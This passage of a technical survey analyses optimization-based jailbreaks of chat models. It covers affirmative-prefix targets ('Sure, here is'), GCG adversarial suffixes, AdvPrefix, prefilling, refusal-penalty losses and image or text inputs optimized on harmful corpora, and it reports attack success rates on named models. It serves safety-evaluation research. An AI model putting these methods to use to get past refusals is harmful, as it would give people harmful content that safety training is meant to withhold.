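# What jailbreak optimization targets reveal about how refusal works inside language models

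## How a chat model comes to refuse, and what an attack optimizes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, using role-play and cover stories. Researchers now also find them with programs that repeatedly change the prompt, often by editing a string appended to the request (an adversarial suffix), and keep the changes that improve some number computed from the model. That number is the attack's target. A target's success or failure on a given model is evidence about how that model produces a refusal, provided one knows what else could have caused the result.

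### Text, one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one. To write an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

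$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on the tokens already written, so the way an answer starts affects everything after it. The formula gives each prompt a distribution over answers, so a model may refuse the same prompt 95 times in 100 and comply the other five. Most attack studies use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so hides this variation. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a model can look robust under greedy decoding yet produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time under ordinary sampling.

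A chat model receives the conversation as one sequence of tokens. The application wraps the user's message in a chat template, which marks the start and end of the user's turn and then the start of the assistant's. The fixed tokens between the request and the answer are called the template tokens. The user cannot edit them, so an attacker never controls the last tokens before the answer. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) identified this as one reason why attacks that had worked on plain language models did badly on chat models.

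Inside the network, every token position carries a vector of (typically) a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for that token, and each layer then adds to it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, where $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$:

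$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention term brings in information from position $i$ and the positions before it. The MLP term comes from a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at position $i$ into probabilities for token $i+1$. The first token of the answer therefore comes from the vector at the last template token, which is why Arditi and colleagues look for refusal in this part of the sequence. Because each layer only adds to the vector, a researcher can also remove or strengthen one of the vector's components and see how the answer changes.

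### Where refusal comes from

Pretraining, or next-token prediction on a very large body of text, produces a base model with little tendency to refuse. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the open model Olmo 3 7B at its released training stages on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. A judge model (a language model that scores whether a response is harmful) labeled 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct version and 3.9% at the end of all training. The base figure probably understates the change, because base models often fail to give any usable answer.

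Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of a request and a model answer. Some of the pairs join a harmful request to a refusal. The loss is the same as before, summed over the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's output distribution. The formula treats a refusal like any other response. The model learns that the tokens of an apology are likely after a certain kind of request, in the same way that it learns to answer a question about cooking. This takes little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that safety prompts make up about 4% of the 2.27 million prompts in the fine-tuning data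 for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B.

Preference training usually comes next. Its data are triples of a request $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the model from before this stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

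The function $\sigma$ squashes its argument to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to the gap. This stage teaches refusal only to the extent that the pairs set a refusal against compliance. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used pairs of that kind on Apertus-8B, after supervised training on their own safety data. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that got a response counted as harmful, fell from 3.0% to 1.4% on requests translated out of English. The pairs for the Olmo 3 reasoning model had another purpose. Their chosen answers came from a strong model and their rejected ones from a weak model, so as to teach better reasoning, and only about 6% of the prompts concerned safety. Latif and colleagues found that the DPO stage *raised* the unsafe rate in both the Instruct and the reasoning versions of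 Olmo 3 7B. (On the developers' own safety tests, the reasoning model's score improved slightly at the same stage, from 65.8 to 67.7, so even the direction of the change depends on the test.)

Most of the refusing therefore seems to arrive with supervised fine-tuning, and Neuwinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion from five model families.

Reinforcement learning can add a further stage, in which the model writes answers and a grader rewards them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI long used this stage to train models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a question about setting off pyrotechnic material at a distance when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded malicious.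 For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score for the answer, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however innocent the request looks.

These choices also affect the inside of the network. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse by three different methods and found that the method changed how the models computed the refusal. A finding about refusal in one chat model may well not carry over to another. A separate worry is that much safety training is shallow, changing mainly the first few tokens of an answer.

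### What an attacker would measure, if it were possible

Suppose an attacker wants an answer to a harmful request $x$ and can send the model any prompt $a$. Let $\mathcal{Y}_x$ be the set of all answers that would satisfy the attacker. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, require such an answer to be harmful, complete, and faithful to the request, which means on topic, detailed and realistic. That excludes an answer that announces instructions and then stops. It also excludes one of their examples, in which a request about planting a bomb on a plane produced advice on sowing seeds. The ideal target is the total probability of everything in the set:

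$$\max_{a} \; S(a), \qquad S(a) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} p(y \mid a)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and each would have to be checked for membership in $\mathcal{Y}_x$. Sampling some answers and counting the harmful ones gives an estimate, but on a model that nearly always refuses, the count starts at zero and stays there under small changes to the prompt, so it can't show which changes are improvements. Carlini and colleagues add that working out how to change a prompt to make a long answer harmful requires generating the answer token by token and tracing the effect back through every step.

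So every attack of this kind uses a proxy target, an easily computed quantity that stands in for $S$. The best known is the probability that the answer opens with an affirmative prefix, a fixed phrase of agreement. Computing this probability takes a single pass through the model. Other attacks use the probability of a fixed harmful text, a judge model's score for a few sampled answers, or a quantity read from the residual stream.

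### Consistent and inconsistent targets

Work on image classifiers had already run into the trouble with proxies. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen published defenses against adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them) and got around all thirteen, although almost every one had come with a test against attacks designed for it. Some of those tests had used a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so that even a perfect optimizer could reach the best possible score and still not fool the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues asked for losses that are *consistent*, where a better score always means a stronger attack. In the notation above, a target $L$ is consistent if

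$$L(a_1) > L(a_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; S(a_1) > S(a_2)$$

for any two prompts $a_1$ and $a_2$.

Two invented prompts show how a proxy can break this rule. The first makes the model open with agreement 60% of the time, but only 1% of those answers turn harmful. The second gets agreement only 20% of the time, but half of those answers are harmful. If we ignore answers with other openings, $S$ is 0.6% for the first prompt and 10% for the second, yet a search that maximizes agreement will keep the first. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a real case close to the first prompt in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. An attack on Gemma 1.1 7B raised the chance of the agreeing opening above 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly.

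An inconsistent target biases an evaluation toward making the model look safer than it is. Finding a jailbreak proves that the model has a weakness, whatever the target was, but a failed search proves only that this search, using this target, did not find one. An evaluator who reports the resulting low success rate as a measurement of the model credits the model for a fault in the target.

It is unclear whether a fully consistent target for language models is possible in practice. Geisler and colleagues argue that the expected score from a well-calibrated judge is consistent in the limit of many samples. Beyer and colleagues think a fully consistent target may not be feasible, and ask for targets that at least track attack success more closely.

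### Reading a success or a failure

When an attack built on a proxy succeeds, this suggests, but does not prove, that refusal depends on whatever the proxy measures. For example, if making agreement likely is enough to get harmful answers, then refusal presumably depends on the opening of the answer. The evidence is limited because a search alters the prompt in many ways at once. Beyer and colleagues note that forcing the opening does not guarantee a harmful answer, and that the result depends partly on which prompts the search procedure tends to find.

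Failure is harder to read, because it has four possible causes: the search, the target, the judge, and the robustness of the model.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested how well attacks find a working prompt when one is known to exist. They used brute force on GPT-2 to construct test cases with a guaranteed solution, then ran two leading text attacks on them. One solved 11.1% of the cases and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The same attacks had succeeded at most 8% of the time against the chat model Vicuna, a result that might have been mistaken for robustness. But when the researchers attacked Mini GPT-4, which attaches an image encoder to Vicuna, by making small continuous changes to an image's pixels, they succeeded every time. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported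 making Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases. Older search methods with the same goal had succeeded in between 0% and 25%.

Small details of the set-up can distort the results just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got success rates of 77% and 85% with two versions of the chat template, and 47% with no system message (the developer's standing instructions at the start of the conversation).

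A judge that misses harmful answers counts successful attacks as failures. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones makes weak attacks look strong. All three public judges that Zhu and colleagues tried, for example, labeled the sowing advice unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, under the conditions that attacks create, judges were on average no better than chance when compared with human labels.

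We can attribute an attack's failure to the model only after ruling out the search, the target and the judge as causes. Hardly any single experiment rules out all three. The more informative experiments change the target while holding the search and the judge fixed, or check the result against measurements inside the network.

### The request sets

The experiments draw their harmful requests from a handful of public collections.

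- **AdvBench** (2023) came out with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and supplies a ready-made opening of agreement for each request. Beyer and colleagues criticize its repetitive wording and its inclusion of requests that not every developer would want refused.
- **HarmBench** (2024) has 200 "standard" requests that make sense by themselves, along with contextual ones that need accompanying text and others about copyrighted material. Many studies use only the standard ones, or a test portion of 159.
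- **HEx-PHI** (2023) holds a few hundred harmful instructions, grouped by the kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

All three sets are in English, and results can differ in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to HarmBench's standard requests in English but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated versions. The sets are also small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A ten-point gap between two targets on a set of that size may therefore be noise.

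## Making the model begin with agreement

In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* made the affirmative prefix the standard target of optimization-based jailbreaks. The paper is better known for its search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to pick replacement tokens for an adversarial suffix. Later work mostly improved the search and kept the target, so much of the published evidence on the robustness of chat models comes from attacks that optimize for the same few words of agreement.

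### The loss and the reasons for it

The prefix is "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Write its tokens as $s = (s_1, \dots, s_H)$, and let $a$ be the whole prompt, including the suffix. The search minimizes

$$L(a) = -\log P(s \mid a) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log P(s_t \mid a, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

The loss is zero if the model always opens with exactly these words, and about 0.69 if it does so half the time. Nothing the model writes after token $H$ affects the loss.

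The attack therefore relies on the model to continue with the rest of the answer once it has produced the opening. The 2023 paper describes an agreeing start as switching the model into a "mode" where it produces the harmful content. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had noticed something similar, and often told models to begin with "Sure". The idea is plausible, since text that begins "Sure, here is" rarely continues with an apology.

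Carlini and colleagues had found that targeting the first token was often enough when they attacked models through images. With text, however, a suffix can make "Sure" likely by cancelling the request. For example, a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke" would achieve a very low loss, but the model would tell a joke instead of answering the original request. Restating the request in the target prefix helps prevent this, because a model that is about to tell a joke is unlikely to begin by introducing instructions for something else. The restatement fixes the topic of the opening but adds no constraint on the text after it.

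Restating the request in the prefix also lets the search optimize one suffix for many requests. The prefix changes with each request while the suffix stays the same, and the search adds up the losses across requests. A fixed harmful text would not allow this, because it answers only one request, and in only one of many possible ways.

With a separate suffix for each request, the attack succeeded on 99% of AdvBench requests with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix found using 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2. The researchers counted an answer as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task.

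Suffixes found on Vicuna also worked on models that weren't used in the search, including GPT-3.5 (34.3% attack success rate) and GPT-4 (34.5%). Telling these two models to start with "Sure, here's" raised the success rate of the bare request from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. An instruction to agree is therefore much less effective than a suffix tuned to make agreement probable. The suffix may also affect the model in ways other than changing its first words.

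One of the paper's plots showed that, as the search went on, attack success on models not used in the search first rose and then began to fall, even though the loss on the models under attack did not get worse. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting to the models under attack.

### The same target on later models

Published success rates for this attack on Llama-2-7B vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists figures of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7% from five papers, all on AdvBench, and suggests that the randomness of the search explains much of the spread. Some of the spread also comes from measuring different things. The 88% is the success rate of a single suffix on the 25 requests used to find it, and the paper that reported it gives 56% for suffixes made separately for each request.

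On Gemma and Llama-3.1, *Sockpuppetting* found the attack about as successful as sending the bare request. The paper attributes this partly to newer models probably having been trained against well-known attacks, and partly to its own version of the search, which stopped early when it made no progress. The success rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran the attack on three later models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. It succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to model size. But the models come from three companies with different safety training, and a short search works less well on a large model, so the decline has several possible explanations. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out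 its reasoning before it answers, so it is unclear how well the idea of an agreeing opening applies to it.

The reported success rate depends about as much on how answers are counted as on the model. Many studies of this attack count an answer as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". By that rule, Tan and colleagues would have reported 93.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 68.7% for Llama-3.2-1B. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) report a more extreme case in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. They searched briefly for a single suffix for Llama-2-7B and tried it on new requests. The model avoided refusal phrases 76% of the time, but both judges that assessed the content scored the attack at zero.

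Counting refusal phrases is a particularly bad check on this target. The search pushes the model away from "I'm sorry" and toward "Sure", and the count then rewards it for the absence of "I'm sorry". An attack can do very well by both measures without getting a single useful answer. (Judges that read the content make errors too, but at least those errors do not follow so directly from what the search was doing.)

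### What comes after the agreement

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how these attacks fail, and labeled 800 responses by hand. The responses came from GCG attacks with the usual prefix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. About 90% of the attacks failed on each of the four models. The researchers sorted the failures into three kinds:

- **Direct refusal.** The model never gives the prefix and declines in the usual way.
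- **Incomplete.** The model gives the prefix and then delivers nothing. It may stop right there, or add a disclaimer and refuse after all.
- **Unfaithful.** The model gives a full answer to something else. In one example it announced the requested guide "in the context of" a video game, and went on to explain the game.

The models had similar overall failure rates but failed in very different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 hardly ever refused and instead agreed, then wrote something harmless or irrelevant. An evaluation that reported only the success rate would have missed this difference.

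The researchers also compared each attack's final loss with its result. Attacks that reached a lower loss got fewer direct refusals, as intended, but more incomplete and unfaithful answers. These later failures offset much of the benefit of getting the model to begin with agreement.

They then removed the search from the experiment by prefilling, which means writing the exact prefix into the model's answer and letting the model continue. The attack still failed, although it should have worked if the only obstacle had been getting the model to say "Sure, here is". I put more weight on this result than on the failure rates because it rules out one of the usual explanations for a failed attack, that the search did not reach its target.

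Wang, Chen and colleagues report in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* that a simple, readable snippet at the start of the output jailbreaks models far more effectively than the usual manipulation of the input. The two findings are compatible, because prefilling can beat a suffix attack that rarely succeeds even if most of the resulting answers are useless, and different snippets can lead to different continuations.

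Gemma-2's behavior reveals less about its refusal than it seems to, because it has at least two possible explanations. The model may recognize the request as harmful and steer toward a safe reading even after agreeing, or a suffix of odd tokens may have garbled the request, so that the model is answering what it understood. The three categories don't distinguish between these explanations because they describe the answers, not their causes. Similarly, the "incomplete" category combines responses that simply stop with responses in which the model agrees and then backs out. Only the second kind suggests that safety training affects more than the opening of a response.

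### Two faults in the target

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to two faults in the target. It is *misspecified*, because an answer can satisfy it without being harmful, complete or on topic. It is also *overconstrained*, because it requires one exact wording when many others would work, and that wording may be unnatural for the model.

Both faults are easy to see if we split the attacker's real aim by opening. Let $o$ range over all possible openings of some fixed length, and let $h(o, a)$ be the probability that an answer to prompt $a$ which starts with $o$ turns out to satisfy the attacker. The ideal target from the previous section is then

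$$S(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, h(o, a)$$

The affirmative-prefix target replaces this sum with $P(s \mid a)$ for a single opening $s$. It is misspecified because it leaves out $h$, and overconstrained because it leaves out all the other openings. *TASO* (2025) similarly separates the chance that the first token is an agreeing one from the chance of success after it. It argues that a suffix search acts directly on the first, while written instructions around the request can improve both.

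The choice between two openings can go wrong in the same way as the choice between two prompts in the previous section. Suppose a search can bring the model to give opening A with probability 0.6 or opening B with probability 0.3, and that 5% of the answers turn harmful after A and 70% after B. Ignoring all other openings, the attacker gets

$$0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03 \qquad \text{from A, and} \qquad 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0.21 \qquad \text{from B.}$$

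Opening B produces harmful answers seven times as often as opening A, although its loss is 1.20 and A's is only 0.51. A better search for A would not close this gap. Even if the model always began with opening A, only 5% of its answers would be harmful, less than a quarter of the rate B already gives.

The experiments show this ceiling. Zhu and colleagues doubled the length of the suffix, which gives the search more room and lowers the final loss. Success with the usual prefix went from 12.8% to 16.4% on Llama-3, from 16.8% to 16.5% on Llama-3.1, and from 11.2% to 9.5% on Gemma-2. Only Llama-2 improved much, from 13.0% to 26.1%. This is consistent with the ceiling because Llama-2 was the model that mostly refused outright, so a stronger search could still raise its success rate.

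The evidence for overconstraint is weaker. The researchers dropped the word "Sure" from the prefix for Llama-3, leaving "Here is" and the request, and ran the attack again. The search reached lower losses, so the original wording had been harder to elicit than necessary. But the success rate stayed the same or rose only slightly. An opening that is easier to elicit helps little if the model doesn't follow it with harmful content.

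A prompt with low loss can fail in other settings too. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) ran the attack on LLaDA, a model that fills in tokens in a flexible order instead of writing from left to right. In one set of candidate prompts, the only one that worked had the third-worst loss. This is a single example, and the opening of an answer may matter less to a model that doesn't have to write it first.

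*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) found the same fault in a task unrelated to safety. Its suffixes are meant to make a model accept what a supplied document says, even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge. In the failed cases, the model stated the planted fact and then argued against it, and items with lower loss failed more often. The paper attributes this to the loss, which only rewards producing a target string and doesn't penalize retracting it afterwards.

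The same paper looked for an opening that would put the model into an accepting mode, as "Sure, here is" does, and found none. On the items where a written instruction worked best, the instruction raised the probability of the planted answer's first token by 0.72 to 0.94 and barely changed the probabilities at later positions. An agreeing opening may therefore be useful only against refusals of harmful requests, where training has made two standard openings compete.

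One obvious repair is to penalize the retraction. *TAO-Attack* (2026) starts from the observation that the usual loss cannot prevent a refusal after the prefix, and adds a term for it:

$$L'(a) = -\log P(s \mid a) + \alpha \log P(r \mid a, s)$$

Here $r$ is a refusal the model gave to an earlier version of the prompt, and $\alpha > 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. Minimizing $L'$ makes the prefix likely and makes that refusal unlikely to follow it. This addresses cases where the model agrees and then refuses. It doesn't address answers that drift to another subject, such as a video game, so it should help little on a model like Gemma-2, which usually fails that way.

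### Choosing the opening to suit the model

Zhu and colleagues still used the opening of a response as the target but changed its wording. Their method, AdvPrefix, selects an opening for each model and request using two criteria, which correspond to the two factors in the formula above. The model should tend to continue the opening with a harmful answer, and the opening should not be too improbable. These criteria conflict because longer openings tend to lead to harmful answers more often but are harder to elicit.

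The table gives the results for the shorter of their two suffix lengths, as a percentage of attacks. For each model, both rows use the same search and the same judge.

| Model | Prefix | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | usual | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | selected | 24.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | usual | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
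| Llama-3 8B | selected | 54.6 | 23.7 | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | usual | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | selected | 45.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | usual | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | selected | 42.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 35.0 |

Attack success rose by a factor of two to four on every model. The search and the judge were held fixed, so the low scores with the usual prefix were largely due to the choice of target. Someone who had tested Llama-3 only with "Sure, here is" would have concluded that it resists about 87% of these attacks.

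The abstract of the published version (NeurIPS 2025) reports a larger increase on Llama-3, from 14% to 80%, but in a different set-up, where the search writes the entire prompt and need not include the harmful request. With the request in place and the longer suffix, success rises from 16% to 70%. The misspecification of the usual prefix is clearest in the set-up that doesn't require the request. Direct refusals on Llama-3 fell there to 16.2%, from 37.3% with the longer suffix, but success did not rise. The attacks that were no longer refused produced incomplete and unfaithful answers instead.

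We can use the table to estimate which of the two faults matters more. If we count every answer that is not a direct refusal as having got past the opening, the share getting past it on Llama-3 rose from 54% to 76%, and the share of those that succeeded rose from 24% to 72%, so most of the gain came from what followed the opening. On Gemma-2, all of the gain came from what followed, because the share getting past the opening fell from 96% to 83% while the success rate among those answers rose from 12% to 51%. Llama-3.1 is the only one of the four models where the two rates improved by about the same proportion.

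Results from a variant that targets several openings at once suggest the same thing. This variant relaxes the overconstraint directly, because its objective rewards any of the selected openings. With the shorter suffix, it raised success on Llama-3.1 from 45% to 60%, but changed the results on the other three models by no more than two percentage points.

The improvement also appeared with a different search method, AutoDAN, where success on Llama-3 rose from 5.2% to 77.9%. It does not depend on the researchers' own judge, which they had also used to select the openings. Scoring with three other judges also showed an improvement on all four models, though its size varied by judge. For the set-up in which the search writes the whole prompt, the starting success rate on Llama-3 ranged from 14% to 38%.

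An outside comparison is much less favorable. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both targets on 100 AdvBench requests as baselines for their own method. On Llama-3-8B, the selected openings did worse than the usual prefix (25% against 42%). Averaged over Llama-3, Vicuna-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, they did slightly better (29.0% against 25.5%).

The difference on Llama-3 is probably too large to be chance. But Xiu and colleagues allowed less than a third as many search steps as Zhu and colleagues, and the usual prefix scored only 27% on Vicuna-7B, down from 99% in 2023. With so few steps, many attacks may have stopped before reaching the opening at all, in which case its quality would hardly matter. The comparison still shows that the advantage of a better target depends on a search strong enough to reach it.

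### Does safety training miss unfamiliar openings?

Zhu and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that newer models may have learned to avoid the well-known agreeing openings, or to correct themselves after one. A trained model almost never gives a harmful answer on its own, so developers who want to teach this avoidance or correction have to construct the harmful openings themselves, and can cover only some of them. On this view, the selected openings work because the training did not include them, and current safety training "fails to generalize to new prefixes".

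This may be right, but the experiments do not establish it, because they vary the opening but not the training. The argument holds only if Llama-3's safety data covered openings like "Sure, here is" and not openings like the selected ones, and neither the success rates nor the failure categories can confirm that.

A simpler explanation is that the selected openings contain more of the answer. The candidates were answers from models without working refusals, cut off at various lengths, so some may start giving the answer rather than just announce it. When a model continues from such an opening, it already has part of the harmful content, so its compliance is weak evidence about whether the wording was familiar. The extra content would also explain why longer openings lead to harmful answers more often.

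Style is another possible cause, since the selection favors wording to which the model assigns high probability. Removing "Sure" made the prefix more natural for Llama-3 without adding content, but success barely changed, which is evidence against style being the main cause. However, this experiment tested only one small change of wording on one model.

The selection method also limits the conclusion. The researchers chose unfamiliar openings that the model had already continued harmfully in a trial, rather than choosing them at random. The results show that such openings exist for nearly any request in the set, which is a problem for defenders because an attacker needs only one. They do not show how the model would respond to a typical opening that did not appear in its training data.

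The inference also fits some models better than others. On Llama-3, incomplete answers fell from 22.1% to 4.1%. If many of these were answers in which the model began to comply and then refused, it did so less often after the selected prefixes than after the usual one. On Gemma-2, the main change was a drop in unfaithful answers, from 67.8% to 35.0%, while direct refusals became more common. The selected prefixes probably helped there by specifying more precisely what to write, rather than by avoiding a refusal that the usual prefix had triggered.

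A direct test would use a model whose safety data are known and compare openings that occur in those data with openings that do not, matched for length and amount of harmful content. If the unfamiliar openings still led to more harmful answers, the failure to generalize would be real.

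## Making the model likely to produce fixed harmful text

An affirmative prefix fixes the opening of an answer and leaves the harmful part to the model. Some attacks fix the harmful part instead. The attacker prepares one or more harmful texts $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and searches for an input $a$ that makes the model likely to produce them, which means minimizing

$$L(a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid a)$$

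An attacker can optimize an input to make the model output one exact string, or to make several dozen harmful sentences (a harmful corpus) more likely. An attacker who uses a corpus hopes the input will make the model more harmful in general, and doesn't care about those particular sentences. In a 2023 experiment, an image optimized on a corpus of insults surprisingly made a model comply with requests involving unrelated crimes. One explanation is that a single switch inside the model controls compliance with all harmful requests, but there are at least three others.

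### One exact string

Besides its better-known requests, AdvBench contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats and misinformation, averaging 16 tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* tried to elicit the first 100 with GCG and counted a success only if the model output the exact string. GCG generated the whole user message, so the prompt contained no harmful request. The success rate was 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 88% on Vicuna-7B.

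If the search finds a prompt that produces the harmful string, safety training has not made that string impossible to elicit. This is weak evidence about whether the model would help with a harmful request, because the model had no request to refuse and gave the attacker no new information. The prompt may have led the model to copy or assemble the words, as an instruction to repeat a sentence would. Running the same search on harmless strings of similar length and predictability would test this. If those were just as hard to elicit, refusal probably did not affect the result.

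The results also depend heavily on how precise the search is. On Llama-2, an older method, AutoPrompt, got the model to comply with 45% of requests when it aimed for an affirmative prefix, but elicited only 3% of the exact strings. GCG did about equally well on both tasks, so the 3% is due to AutoPrompt's limits rather than the strength of Llama-2's safety training.

### From one string to a corpus

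The idea of using a corpus is older than refusal training. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short token sequences that push a model toward a chosen output whatever text the user adds. Because GPT-2's continuation has to fit the user's text, they could not aim for one fixed sentence, so they aimed for racist statements in general. Thirty handwritten statements were enough to find a trigger that made the smallest GPT-2 produce an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 samples. The trigger included the name of a racial group, but that word alone had this effect in only 2 of 100 samples.

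The experiment showed that optimizing an input to make thirty racist statements likely also led GPT-2 to produce other racist statements. This is much less than a jailbreak, because GPT-2 had no refusal training to overcome and its outputs stayed on the topic of the target.

### An image optimized on insults

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Henderson and colleagues applied the same idea to chat models that accept images. In such a model, an encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors (32 in MiniGPT-4), which the language model processes alongside the text vectors. The researchers searched for an image that made a corpus of 66 derogatory sentences likely (21 against a gender, 28 against a race and 17 against humanity as a whole), with no request in the prompt. They then paired the image with harmful instructions. They reasoned that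 tuning the input of a frozen model can work much like fine-tuning the model itself, so the sentences would act as a few examples of a "jailbroken mode".

Their main tests used the 13B version of MiniGPT-4, which is built on Vicuna. They wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled ten answers to each and read the answers themselves. Separately, they gave the model 1,225 phrases from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a classifier for toxic language. They also repeated the attack with 32 text tokens in place of the image, using the same corpus and loss. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for each category and, in the last column, the percentage of toxic continuations.

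| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 |
| Slightly altered image | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Unrestricted image | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 |
| Optimized text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 |

Identity attacks and hostility to humanity are close to the subject of the corpus, so the other two categories are a better test of generalization. With the unrestricted image, harmful answers rose by 42 points for disinformation and 34 points for violence and crime, where they included instructions for arson.

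The percentages fit a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions, so the last category probably includes only 30 answers. If that split is right, the overall rate of harmful answers rose from about 40% to 82% with the unrestricted image, but only to 46% with the optimized text.

Qi and colleagues tested two other models, but only on toxic continuations. The rate rose from 34.2% to 61.3% on InstructBLIP, also built on Vicuna, and from 9.2% to 52.3% on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Images made for MiniGPT-4 raised the rate to as much as 57.5% on InstructBLIP but only to 17.9% on LLaVA, so the effect seems to depend on the language model behind the image encoder.

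### The argument for a shared switch

The step from this result to a claim about how refusal works needs four premises.

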